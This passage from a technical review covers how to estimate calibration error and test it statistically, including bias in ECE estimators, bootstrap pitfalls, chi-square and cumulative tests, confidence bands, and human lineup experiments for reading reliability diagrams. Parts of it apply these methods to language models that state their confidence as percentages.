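The formulas that Roelofs and colleagues fitted all give rising calibration curves, so the sweep's assumption holds in all their simulations. Berta and colleagues avoided this restriction by starting from the predictions of 176 real classifiers, trained on 22 tabular datasets. They used a separate machine-learning model to learn each calibration curve from at least 8,000 outcomes, then replaced the real outcomes of the test cases with new ones drawn using the learned curve's probabilities. The confidences are therefore real, the curve can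 have almost any shape, and the true error is known.

The test sets had between 947 and 9,632 cases, and most models were well calibrated, with a median true error of 1.2 points. The table shows results for six of the 17 estimators. The typical ratio is the median of the estimate divided by the true error.

| Estimator | Error estimated | Typical ratio | Share of estimates that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
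| Binned ECE, equal-width | Absolute | 1.33 | 88% |
| Binned ECE, equal-mass | Absolute | 1.21 | 75% |
| Smooth ECE | Absolute | 1.43 | 87% |
| Kernel estimate of the curve | Absolute | 2.20 | 97% |
| V-ECE | Absolute | 0.84 | 27% |
| Debiased estimator, equal-width | Squared | 0.97 | 45% |

The results confirm the advantage of equal-mass bins on different kinds of data and curves. They also support the debiased estimator, which was nearly unbiased for the squared error, while V-ECE estimates were typically only half the true value. The main text ranks V-ECE as significantly more accurate for squared error, but in the detailed results in the appendix, the debiased estimator is slightly more accurate and the difference is not significant. The comparison did not include the sweep, so it did not test how the sweep performs on curves that sometimes fall.

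An estimator with a large bias can still rank models well. Across datasets with eight models each, rankings by equal-width ECE had an average correlation of 0.79 with the true rankings, compared with 0.66 for V-ECE. Models tested on the same cases tend to have similarly inflated scores, so their order stays mostly the same. This does not help when comparing scores from test sets of different sizes.

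Berta and colleagues acknowledge that their learned curves contain estimation noise and may be rougher than the real ones. That would make the errors harder to recover, especially for estimators that fit simple curves.

### Less bias, but not always less error

An unbiased estimator can still be far from the truth in a single evaluation. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) measured both bias and the typical size of the error. They simulated medical prediction models, some calibrated and some missing part of the true relationship, and tested them on 250 to 4,000 patients. They estimated each calibration curve by smoothing and averaged its distance from the diagonal.

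The simulations compared four corrections. One adapts Kumar and colleagues' heuristic for binned ECE to smoothed curves, and like the original it removes too little noise when the model is nearly calibrated. A new method, Global Inversion, shrinks all the gaps by a common factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps plus noise would produce the measured average. On the five-level model's 500 answers, Global Inversion lowers the ECE estimate from 3.8 to 2.3 points, while the older correction lowers it to 3.0.

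For perfectly calibrated models, the uncorrected error averaged 2.45 points with one common smoothing method. The older correction removed 43% of this error, and Global Inversion removed 66%. For miscalibrated models, Global Inversion reduced the average size of the bias by 72%, from 0.87 to 0.24 points, but the mean absolute error of single estimates fell only from 1.27 to 1.24 points. With another smoothing method, it increased the absolute error by 10%. Bias correction is therefore most useful when a model may be close to calibrated or when an evaluator averages many estimates. For a single small sample from a clearly miscalibrated model, random variation is a larger problem than bias.

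This also limits what we can conclude from the ranking by Roelofs and colleagues, who focused on bias because an evaluator can estimate variance by resampling. A 0.16-point difference in bias would be hard to notice in a single evaluation.

### Neighbours and kernels

Several newer estimators have done well in their inventors' tests. Peng, Alamzadeh and Ester (2023), in *Better Calibration Error Estimation for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, compare each answer's confidence with the accuracy of its nearest neighbours, so the groups overlap instead of forming separate bins. They report almost no underestimation for uncalibrated models and less overestimation for recalibrated ones. But their abstract also says the debiased and sweep estimators err in the opposite directions, overestimating before recalibration and underestimating after it. The other simulations fit the first pattern better,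 with underestimation before recalibration and overestimation after it. Overlapping groups do not remove noise. If each group has 100 answers and no correction for noise is subtracted, a calibrated model with confidences like the five-level model's would still have an estimated error of about 3 points.

Kernel estimators have had mixed results, which seem to depend on bandwidth. Berta and colleagues tested one with a bandwidth chosen by maximum likelihood, and it gave an estimate more than twice the true error. In *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), a kernel estimator with a fixed bandwidth came close to its reference value on CIFAR-10 with a couple of hundred images. That reference came from all 10,000 test images rather than from a known curve, so the result shows stability more than accuracy. The bandwidth rule also affected the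 results of Zhou and colleagues' synthetic tests.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Priors with Experience*, instead assume that the calibration curve belongs to a family derived from beta distributions. They prove that their method needs 3/B as many answers as histogram binning with B bins, or one fifth as many with 15 bins. This saving depends on the family containing a curve close to the true one. They also generate test data from chosen curves and confidence distributions. If those curves come from the family an estimator is based on, the test will favour that estimator, so a fair comparison also needs curves from outside the family.

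### Changing only the sample size

Researchers can observe part of an estimator's bias without knowing the true error by measuring the same model on samples of different sizes. The true error stays the same, so any systematic change in the average estimate comes from the estimator.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues did this with a model that predicts deaths after heart attacks. Its average calibration error fell from 1.30 points with 500 patients to 0.44 with 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have had an average error of 1.20 points with 500 patients, so nearly all of the apparent error in the small samples could have been noise.

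Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) provide similar evidence for a language model in *The Confidence Trap*. They took the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave to "him" or "her" in 771 sentences about people's occupations. An answer counted as correct if it matched human annotators' judgement of which version was stereotyped, so accuracy here means agreement with a human bias. They drew 100 random subsets of each size.

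| Answers in each subset | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The mean fell by only 2.3 points because this model is badly miscalibrated, and noise adds little to large gaps. A calibrated model with the five-level model's confidences would score about 10 points on 50 answers and 3.2 on 500.

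The standard deviation of 0.8 points for subsets of 500 answers understates how much independent samples of that size would vary. Each subset contains almost two thirds of the same 771 sentences, so the subsets overlap heavily. Correcting for this overlap raises the standard deviation to about 1.3 points. Subsampling also cannot reveal errors that remain in the full dataset, such as opposite gaps that cancel inside a bin.

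### Language models that use round numbers

Researchers already apply these results to language models. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements and cites the findings of Roelofs and colleagues. But those findings come from image classifiers with continuous confidences, while language models asked for a percentage often answer with one of a few round numbers. A literature search found no simulations with such clustered confidences.

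How software bins answers with the same confidence can change the estimated ECE. Suppose a calibrated model gives 500 answers: 50 at 80% confidence, 200 at 90%, 200 at 95% and 50 at 99%. With 15 equal-width bins, only three bins contain answers, and the average ECE is 1.6 points. If software instead sorts the answers and cuts the list into 15 equal parts, it splits answers with the same confidence among several small bins, and the average ECE rises to 3.6 points. Equal-mass bins would then be worse than equal-width ones, the opposite of the result for image classifiers. Software that keeps tied answers together avoids this problem, and the average ECE is about 1.7 points if each confidence value has its own bin.

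The calibration curve for stated percentages may also fall in places, unlike any of the curves fitted by Roelofs and colleagues. An evaluator can test how much this matters by running simulations with the model's actual confidences and several assumed curves, including one with alternating gaps. If the preferred estimator changes with the curve, the evaluator cannot use the simulations to decide which one to use, because the real curve is unknown.

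Standard simulations also treat every answer as independent. Benchmark questions often come in groups, such as sentences built from the same template, and a model may get a whole group right or wrong together. As an extreme case, suppose 500 questions form 100 groups of five, with identical confidences and outcomes within each group. The set contains only as much information as 100 independent questions, so the noise floor would be more than twice as high as in a simulation with 500 independent answers.

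## Confidence intervals, tests and bands for a reliability diagram

An evaluator with one test set gets one estimate of calibration error and needs to know how far it might be from the truth. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which works well for accuracy but badly for expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator draws 500 answers with replacement from the original 500, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times, computes the ECE of each new set, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

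### Why the bootstrap misleads

The measured gap in each bin already contains noise, and bootstrap resampling adds about as much again. In a plain average, such as accuracy, the extra noise doesn't shift the centre of the results. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so the extra noise pushes it upwards. On 500 answers, a calibrated model with the five-level model's confidences has an average ECE of 3.2 points, although its true error is zero. Resampling doubles the variance of the noise, which makes the noise √2 times as large, so the average ECE of the bootstrapped sets is about 4.5 points.

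The five-level model has an ECE of 3.8 points on 500 answers. Bootstrap resamples of those answers have an average ECE of 4.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 7.7. Such an interval almost never reaches zero, because a resample has zero ECE only if accuracy exactly equals mean confidence in every bin. An evaluator who took an interval that excludes zero as proof of miscalibration would therefore wrongly judge almost every calibrated model to be miscalibrated.

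Published intervals are skewed upward in the same way. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested a small model that chooses among options the user supplies. On 1,065 questions, its ECE was 7.3 points, with a bootstrap interval from 6.2 to 10.3. The interval extends 3.0 points above the estimate and only 1.1 below it, even though noise has probably already made the estimate too high.

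Bootstrapping the debiased squared error doesn't solve the problem. For a model with one bin per confidence level, the bootstrap average of the debiased estimate equals the uncorrected squared error, apart from small changes in bin sizes. For the five-level model on 500 answers, this average is 0.0015, while the debiased estimate is −0.00025. The debiased estimator never multiplies an answer's residual by itself, but a resampled set contains duplicates, and multiplying the residuals of two copies of an answer has the same effect. The correction therefore removes the bias from resampling noise but leaves the bias from noise in the original sample.

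*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested this bootstrap in simulations of 100 answers. When the true error was small, the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained it much less than 90% of the time.

### An interval for the squared error

Sun and colleagues instead work out how the debiased estimate varies from sample to sample. The difficulty is that it varies differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models. If a bin has a true gap g and noise e, the measured squared gap is

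$$(g+e)^2 = g^2 + 2ge + e^2.$$

When g is not zero, the term 2ge dominates in large samples and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When g is zero, only $e^2$ remains, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a calibrated model with five levels, going from 500 to 5,000 answers cuts the standard deviation of the debiased estimate tenfold, from 0.0012 to 0.00012. If the five-level model's measured gaps are real, the standard deviation falls only about fourfold, from 0.0019 to 0.0005.

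For a miscalibrated model, Sun and colleagues prove that the estimate is roughly normal in large samples, with variance $\sigma_1^2/n$. Write r(C) for the true gap at confidence C and a(C) for the true accuracy there. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 = \operatorname{Var}\bigl[r(C)^2\bigr] + 4\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(C)^2\,a(C)\,(1-a(C))\bigr].$$

This formula gives zero for a calibrated model, so that case needs its own calculation. Their procedure estimates $\sigma_1$ from the bins, builds an interval around the estimate, and adjusts it to exclude negative values. It then includes zero in the interval if a calibrated model could easily have produced an estimate as large as the one observed. Taking square roots converts the result to percentage points.

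For the five-level model, the procedure gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 5.4 points on 500 answers, and from 2.4 to 4.7 points on 5,000. These figures are rough because the theory assumes continuous confidences that cover the whole range, a smooth calibration curve, and a number of bins that grows with the sample at a suitable rate. Stated percentages don't meet the first condition.

In the simulations, the new intervals contained the true error about as often as they should and were shorter than those from two other general-purpose methods. On real data, the choice of method can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated error was 4.5 points. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0 to 11.3 points and excluded zero, while the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3 points and included it.

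### Upper bounds that hold at any sample size

The interval of Sun and colleagues is exact only in the limit of large samples. Ciosek and colleagues give up some precision for a guarantee that holds at every sample size. They fit a calibration curve to one part of the data and measure its average distance from the diagonal on another part. The true error cannot exceed that distance plus the average error of the fitted curve, so they bound both:

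$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{measured distance} + \text{sampling margin} + \text{margin for the fitted curve}.$$

The last margin requires some limit on how irregular the true curve can be. The evaluator can assume that the curve's total variation is limited, or can smooth the curve by adding a little random noise to every confidence. Ciosek and colleagues advise adding noise where possible and assuming limited variation otherwise. They consider the problem intractable in practice without either.

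Both guarantees are loose. With 5,000 answers split in half and a curve that rises from about 50% to 90%, just one component of the limited-variation bound adds about 8 points. The noise method does better but must still allow for very steep curves. With noise about 1.6 points wide, which barely affected discrimination in tests by Ciosek and colleagues, the slope can be as high as 32, so accuracy could climb from 0 to 100% within about 3 points of confidence.

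With ten million answers, the noise method bounds the error to within about 1 or 2 points (the paper gives both figures). In theory the margin shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. Extrapolated to 5,000 answers, the margin would be 13 to 25 points, which is too wide for most evaluations of language models.

Much of this drawback comes from guarding against unlikely curves. In tests with four artificial curves, ordinary ECE was very close to the true value for three but stayed far from it for the fourth, however much data was used. An evaluator cannot tell from the data alone which kind of curve produced them.

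### Testing for perfect calibration

To test whether a perfectly calibrated model could plausibly have produced the data, an evaluator can use the same simulation that gives the noise floor, with ECE or any other score. The p-value is the share of simulated scores at least as large as the score on the real data.

Lane describes a variant called consistency resampling, which also resamples the confidences. Both the original method and this variant simulate new outcomes from a model that is calibrated by construction, whereas the ordinary bootstrap reuses the real outcomes, including their noise.

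On 500 answers, a calibrated model would have an ECE at least as high as the five-level model's 3.8 about a quarter of the time, but on 5,000 answers it essentially never would.

For a model with few confidence levels, the chi-square test gives nearly the same answer without simulation. It divides each squared gap by the variance that chance alone would give it, and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_b \frac{n_b\,(a_b - c_b)^2}{c_b(1-c_b)}$$

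With 100 answers per level, the five levels contribute 0.65, 0.40, 1.33, 0.71 and 3.37, for a total of 6.45. A calibrated model would average 5, one for each level, and would reach at least 6.45 with probability 0.26. With 1,000 answers per level, the total is 64.5, which a calibrated model would reach about once in 700 billion samples.

More than half of the total comes from the top level, 95% confidence. The gap there is 4 points, the same as at 55% confidence. ECE counts the two gaps equally, but the one at 95% is stronger evidence of miscalibration because chance produces much smaller gaps at that level.

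This calculation also applies to the reader who saw overconfidence at the right-hand end of the diagram. A calibrated model would make at least 9 errors in 100 answers at 95% confidence about 6% of the time. Because the reader picked out this level after seeing all five, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of five calibrated levels would look this unusual, which is nearly 30%. For 90 or more errors in 1,000 answers, the probability at that level alone is about one in ten million, so looking at five levels makes no practical difference.

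The evaluator has to bin continuous confidences before using a chi-square test. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard check in medical statistics since 1980, does this. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) note in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* that its results can be unstable because the choice of bins is arbitrary.

T-Cal, the test that Lee and colleagues propose, instead computes the debiased squared error with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and rejects calibration if any result is too large compared with what a calibrated model would give. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it splits that 5% among the comparisons. This rate holds without the smoothness assumption, which affects only how much miscalibration the test can detect. In simulations with rapidly oscillating curves, a version of T-Cal whose bins became finer as the sample grew detected far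 more miscalibration than a test that used ECE with fixed bins.

Lee and colleagues also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, using T-Cal for continuous confidences and binomial tests for discrete ones. They rejected the hypothesis that the classifier was calibrated for one with an ECE of 0.62 points, but not for another with an ECE of 1.13 points. Ranking the two by ECE would have wrongly suggested that the evidence of miscalibration was stronger for the second.

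### Tests on cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid bins by adding up the errors in order of confidence. After sorting the answers, they plot the running total

$$S_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(Y_i - C_i)$$

against k/n. For a calibrated model the line wanders around zero. Where the model is overconfident the line slopes down, and the slope equals the gap between accuracy and confidence. The test statistic is either the line's greatest distance from zero or its range from top to bottom.

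If the model is calibrated, the running total behaves like a random walk, so the theory of Brownian motion gives its usual extent. In large samples, its greatest distance from zero averages about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the final total. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (Tygert, 2022) covers how to turn both statistics into p-values.

For the five-level model, the running total after each level is −0.8, −0.2, −1.2, −0.6 and −1.4 points. The alternating gaps mostly cancel, so the line stays near zero. The table compares this test with the chi-square test. The table's last row describes a different model, which is overconfident by 4 points at every level.

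| Measured gaps (points) | Answers | p-value, chi-square | p-value, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, +3, −5, +3, −4 | 500 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| −4, +3, −5, +3, −4 | 5,000 | about 10⁻¹² | 0.03 |
| −4 at every level | 500 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The cumulative test is better at detecting consistent overconfidence, because errors of the same sign accumulate, while the chi-square test is far better at detecting gaps that alternate in sign. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues stress that their cumulative method leaves the analyst nothing to adjust. This is true of the statistic itself, but an analyst who runs both tests and reports the one with the smaller p-value is still making a choice after seeing the data.

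A small p-value does not mean that the calibration error is large. Lane warns that a large enough sample will always lead to rejection, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues applied their test to an image classifier's predictions for all 1.28 million images in the ImageNet training set. The running total moved 112 standard deviations from zero, which rules out calibration, but its greatest distance from zero was only 3.3 points. Their plot also showed that the model was well calibrated on the third of images with confidence of at least 97%.

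### Consistency bars on the diagram

A test gives one result for the whole diagram. To help readers judge individual points, Bröcker and Smith proposed in 2007 adding consistency bars, which mark where a calibrated model's points would usually fall. The evaluator simulates a calibrated model as before, records the accuracy in each bin, and draws a bar around the diagonal that covers 95% of the simulated values. The table gives approximate bars for the five-level model, in percentage points.

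| Confidence | Measured gap | 95% bar, 100 answers per level | 95% bar, 1,000 answers per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −4 | ±9.8 | ±3.1 |
| 0.65 | +3 | ±9.3 | ±3.0 |
| 0.75 | −5 | ±8.5 | ±2.7 |
| 0.85 | +3 | ±7.0 | ±2.2 |
| 0.95 | −4 | ±4.3 | ±1.4 |

The bars make it easy to tell apart two diagrams that looked identical without them. With 100 answers per level, all five points are inside their bars, though the top one is near the edge. With 1,000, all five are outside, though the one at 65% only just is.

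Each bar has a 5% error rate, so a calibrated model has at least one point outside its bar 23% of the time with five bins and 40% of the time with ten. Using 99% bars for five bins brings the overall rate back to about 5%. With those wider bars and 1,000 answers per level, the points at 75%, 85% and 95% are still outside.

Many diagrams instead have error bars around the measured points. Readers should check what the bars represent. Lane's example uses one standard error in each direction, and bars of that length would miss the diagonal at about a third of the points even if the model were calibrated.

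### Isotonic curves and honest bands

Consistency bars show whether the data are compatible with the diagonal. When the model is not perfectly calibrated, a confidence band is more informative because it shows which calibration curves are compatible with the data.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, who showed how much the Niamey rain diagrams depended on the number of bins, replaced the bins with an isotonic curve, the non-decreasing curve that minimises the squared distance to the outcomes. An evaluator can compute it by starting with one group for each distinct confidence and merging neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. The data determine the groups, so nobody has to choose a number of bins. The five-level model's accuracies of 51%, 68%, 70%, 88% and 91% already rise, so the method leaves them unchanged. If accuracy at 75% confidence had been 66% instead of 70%,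 the method would have merged that level with the one below and given both an accuracy of 67%.

A reliable band is harder to build around an isotonic curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that simple resampling is inconsistent for such curves. The standard large-sample theory covers only one confidence value at a time and depends on the curve's unknown slope. They therefore build their "honest" band from exact limits for binomial proportions, assuming only that the curve never falls.

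Since the curve never falls, the true accuracy at 75% confidence is no higher than the average true accuracy of the block of answers with confidence between 75% and 80%. An upper limit on that average therefore also holds at 75% confidence and at every lower confidence. Similarly, a lower limit on the average holds at 80% and at every higher confidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues compute both limits for every possible block of neighbouring answers. At each confidence, they keep the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit.

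All the limits have to hold at once. With N distinct confidences there are N(N + 1)/2 blocks and twice as many limits, so each limit may fail with probability at most

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{N^2 + N},$$

where α is 0.05 for a 95% band. The five-level model has 30 limits, so each may fail once in 600 samples. At 95% confidence, the band then runs from about 80% to 97% accuracy with 100 answers per level, and from 88% to 93.5% with 1,000. The second range lies entirely below 95%, which confirms the overconfidence there and shows how large it could be.

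If 5,000 answers all have different confidences, the band has 25 million limits, and each may be wrong in only two of every billion samples. For a block of 500 answers with accuracy near 75%, the limits are about 11 percentage points above and below that accuracy, compared with 4 for an ordinary 95% interval. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore recommend at least 5,000 observations. Rounding the confidences reduces the number of limits and usually narrows the band. In their simulations with non-decreasing curves, the 95% band covered the true curve more than 99.8% of the time, so it is wider than it needs to be.

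The evaluator can partly check the assumption that the curve never falls. If the assumption is false, the upper limit may drop below the lower limit at some confidence, which rejects the assumption at the chosen error rate. When the model states its confidence as a percentage, a falling curve is quite possible, and the evaluator can instead use a separate binomial interval for each percentage, which does not require the assumption.

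Dimitriadis and colleagues demonstrated their band on three models that predict low birth weight, using a million births for validation. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three models with p-values near zero. But one model's band was very narrow and contained the whole diagonal. At a predicted risk of 5%, its band for the true risk ran from 4.6% to 6.7%. The bands for the other two models missed the diagonal and showed where their predictions were wrong.

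### Showing that a model is close to calibrated

None of the results on 500 answers shows that the five-level model is calibrated. Its chi-square p-value is 0.26 and all its points are inside their consistency bars, but this only means that the data do not rule out calibration. If the measured gaps were the true ones, the chi-square test would miss them about half the time. An evaluator who counted a failure to reject calibration as success could make almost any model pass by testing it on fewer questions.

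Khan and Misri classed the ECE of their smallest group, which had only 25 questions, as within chance, but at that size chance alone could produce an ECE of 20 points. Lee and colleagues state that failing to reject calibration is not the same as accepting it, although they write "accept" in their results table for the models that passed. Sun and colleagues say that, unlike the bootstrap, their interval for the Alzheimer's model suggests that the model is not miscalibrated. But that interval is equally compatible with an error of 8 points.

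To support a claim of good calibration, the evaluator has to reverse the hypotheses. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the model is miscalibrated by more than a margin fixed beforehand, and rejecting it supports the claim that the error is smaller. A confidence band can serve as this test. If the margin is 10 points and the whole band lies within 10 points of the diagonal, the evaluator can conclude that the true curve does too. Small samples make good calibration harder to show, because they give wide bands.

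For the five-level model, binomial intervals that hold jointly at all five levels put the curve within 18 points of the diagonal with 500 answers and within 9 points with 5,000. The model would therefore pass a test with a 10-point margin only with the larger sample, even though that sample is also strong evidence that the model is not perfectly calibrated. The two results are compatible, and a user may care only about whether the model is within the margin.

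Joint intervals are stricter than this one claim requires. A false claim passes only if every level passes, including the one with the largest true gap. If that level wrongly passes at most 5% of the time, so does the whole test. An ordinary 90% interval at each level, with 5% on each side, is therefore enough, and it reduces the supported margins to about 13 points on 500 answers and 7.5 on 5,000.

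An evaluator can use the same calculation to decide how many questions to ask. With a 5-point margin and 100 answers per confidence level, even a perfectly calibrated model could not pass, because the interval for answers given at 55% confidence extends more than 8 points on each side. With 1,000 answers per level, the model would pass about three times in four.

Weaker claims need less data. An upper limit on the average error, such as the one from Sun and colleagues or Ciosek and colleagues, supports a claim about the average but not about each level. Estimating the net gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy takes even less data. On 500 answers, the five-level model's accuracy is 1.4 points below its mean confidence, with a 90% interval from 4.5 points below to 1.7 above. This supports the claim that the model's mean confidence is within 5 points of its accuracy, but overconfidence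 at some levels could still be canceling underconfidence at others.

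## Experiments with human viewers: hiding the real plot among simulated ones

Someone who sees overconfidence at the right-hand end of the five-level model's diagram is making a judgement with an unknown error rate. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed two ways to measure or control that rate, an approach now known as visual inference. The plot replaces the test statistic, and a human viewer replaces the test. The viewer compares the real plot with null plots, which show data simulated under the null hypothesis. For a reliability diagram, the null hypothesis is that the model is perfectly calibrated.

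Choosing a numerical test after seeing the gaps raises the false-alarm rate. Visual inference helps with this problem because the viewer does not have to name a pattern in advance. Any feature a viewer notices in the real plot could also appear in a null plot, so the error rate covers every feature the viewer might respond to.

### Learning what noise looks like

In the Rorschach protocol, named after the inkblot test, the viewer looks at a series of null plots and reports any structure they see. Every such report is a false alarm, so the share of plots that prompt one estimates the viewer's false-alarm rate. The protocol does not fix this rate at a chosen level, and Buja and colleagues expect it to differ between analysts.

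Viewers who know that every plot is simulated may stop looking carefully. Buja and colleagues therefore suggest that software insert the real plot, with a known probability, at a random place in the series, so that neither the viewer nor the person running the session knows whether it appeared. The R package nullabor has a function for this, *The Rorschach protocol*, in which the user sets the probability.

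Anyone who reads reliability diagrams would benefit from some practice with null plots. A reader might call a model miscalibrated whenever any point is more than 5 percentage points from the diagonal. With the five-level model's confidences, this rule would wrongly reject about six in ten calibrated models at 100 answers per level, but fewer than one in 300 at 1,000 answers per level. Looking at 20 null plots for the right sample size would at least show readers which of these situations they are in.

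### Hiding the real plot

In the second protocol, the lineup, software places the real plot at a random position among null plots, usually 19 of them. A viewer who has not seen the real plot then picks the plot that looks most different from the rest. If the model is calibrated, the real plot comes from the same process as the 19 null plots, so any viewer, however skilled, has a 1/20 chance of picking it. A correct pick therefore has a p-value of 0.05.

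With K independent viewers, the number who pick the real plot by chance follows a binomial distribution. The visual p-value is the probability that at least as many would pick it as actually did:

$$\Pr(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^{j}\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{K-j}$$

If two of five viewers pick the real plot, the p-value is 1 − 0.7738 − 0.2036 = 0.023. If only one does, it is 0.23. (Buja and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, which must be a misprint, since more correct picks would then give weaker evidence.)

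The viewers must not have seen the real plot before, because they might recognise it even if nothing about it is unusual. An analyst can serve as the viewer once, if software hides the real plot's position, but a second attempt is not valid. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that analysts look at the lineup before any other plot.

### Viewers who share the same panels

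The binomial formula fails when viewers all look at the same 20 panels. Many of them will pick a panel that happens to look odd, and that panel can be the real one by chance.

Loy, Hofmann and Cook (2017), in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, report a lineup in which 11 of 73 viewers picked the real plot. The plots showed how two test scores were related in 65 London schools. If the viewers had chosen independently, the p-value would be 0.00098. After adjusting for the shared panels, Loy and colleagues give 0.0171, about 17 times as large. (Their results table has slightly different counts for this lineup, 10 of 68.)

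They also showed the same real plot with four other sets of null plots, and the share of viewers who picked it ranged from 9% to 21%. The effect was even clearer after they added the missing term to their statistical model and simulated new null plots. Between 60 and 76 viewers saw each of five lineups, and 0, 7, 11, 0 and 0 of them picked the real plot. Independent guessing would give three or four picks in each lineup.

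The size of the adjustment depends on how much the null plots differ in visual interest. VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, model these differences with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to divide a total into random shares. When its parameter α is small, a few panels attract most of the picks. For 11 picks out of 73, the p-value is 0.07 if α is 1, and 0.11 if α is 0.1, as in an example for the software package *vinference*.

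In the extreme case, all viewers rank the panels in the same order. Five viewers of one lineup provide no more evidence than one, and the chance that all five pick a calibrated model's plot is 1 in 20. The binomial formula gives 1 in 3.2 million. Giving each viewer a new set of 19 null plots helps, but all five lineups still share the real plot. All five viewers would pick it only if it were the oddest of 96 plots, a chance of 1 in 96.

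An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by setting a stricter rule beforehand, which rejects calibration only if the real panel gets more picks than any other panel in the lineup. If the model is calibrated, all 20 panels have the same chance of getting the most picks, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, however much the viewers agree. Extra viewers make the rule better at detecting miscalibration, but a p-value below 0.05 requires more null plots.

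### How viewers compare with numerical tests

In *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) compared lineups with conventional tests such as the t-test, which checks whether a variable helps predict an outcome. They simulated data with effects of known size and recruited viewers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In one experiment, viewers had to find the scatterplot with the steepest slope.

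Viewers detected effects about as often as the conventional test did, and more often when the effects were large. They did much better than the test when contaminated data violated its assumptions, and some individuals beat the test on the hardest tasks. But viewers knew from the questions which feature to look for. Someone who has to find the "most different" reliability diagram doesn't have that information and may do worse.

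Li and colleagues used a more open question and a task closer to reading reliability diagrams. They plotted the residuals of regression models, the differences between observed and predicted values, which should show no pattern if the model is right. Some of the simulated models left out a curve in the data, and others treated the noise as constant when it varied. In total, 443 participants made 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups. They could pick several plots or none, and had to explain any pick.

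The main comparison used lineups with evenly spread predictions, each of which 11 people had evaluated.

| Problem with the model | Rejected by the conventional test | Rejected by viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed curve | 69% | 32% |
| Unequal noise | 76% | 56% |

In every disagreement but one, the conventional test rejected the lineup and the viewers did not. In the exception, the test's p-value was 0.056. A stricter significance level made the conventional tests reject less often, but they still did not fully agree with the viewers.

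Li and colleagues consider the viewers' verdicts more useful, because many of the departures that only the tests detected were too small to affect later analysis. This argument is partly circular, because they judged which departures were large enough to matter by looking at example plots. They also acknowledge that how much departure is too much is still an open question. In calibration, even a small gap can matter. The five-level model's gap at 95% confidence nearly doubles its errors there, but it is easy to miss on an axis that runs from 0 to 100%. A margin based on how people will use the model is a better guide to a gap's importance than whether viewers notice it.

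The viewers had a clearer advantage on patterns that the conventional test was not set up for. The test for a missed curve requires a setting for how complicated the curve might be, which viewers did not need. With the usual setting, the test was much worse at detecting a curve with many turning points. But viewers of a reliability diagram would still miss errors that cancel inside its bins.

### Differences between viewers, lineups and designs

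In *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014), the same team combined ten experiments covering 2,321 participants and 1,911 lineups. Individual skill varied substantially, but demographic differences had little effect. For a lineup of average difficulty, their statistical model predicts that a young American woman would pick the real plot 38% of the time with a graduate degree and 34% of the time with a high-school education. Practice made people faster but generally not more accurate in the three experiments that tested it. In another experiment, the position of the real plot made no difference.

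The difficulty of the lineup mattered far more. Under the same statistical model, the woman with a high-school education would pick the real plot about 83% of the time in a lineup one standard deviation easier than average, and 5% of the time in one that was one standard deviation harder. An evaluator therefore gains more from using several sets of null plots than from recruiting experts.

How hard it is to find the real plot depends on how far it is from the null plots and how much the null plots differ from each other. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read*, measured this with numerical distances between plots. Their general-purpose measure divides each plot into cells and compares the number of data points in each cell. They found that the best measure depends on the type of plot and the question, so they also built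 separate measures for box plots, regression lines and groups of points. For reliability diagrams, a natural choice would be the difference in accuracy at each confidence level, divided by the expected noise at that level. Before recruiting viewers, an evaluator could use it to check whether an unusually extreme null plot has made a lineup too hard. To keep the test valid, any rule for replacing null plots must treat all 20 panels alike.

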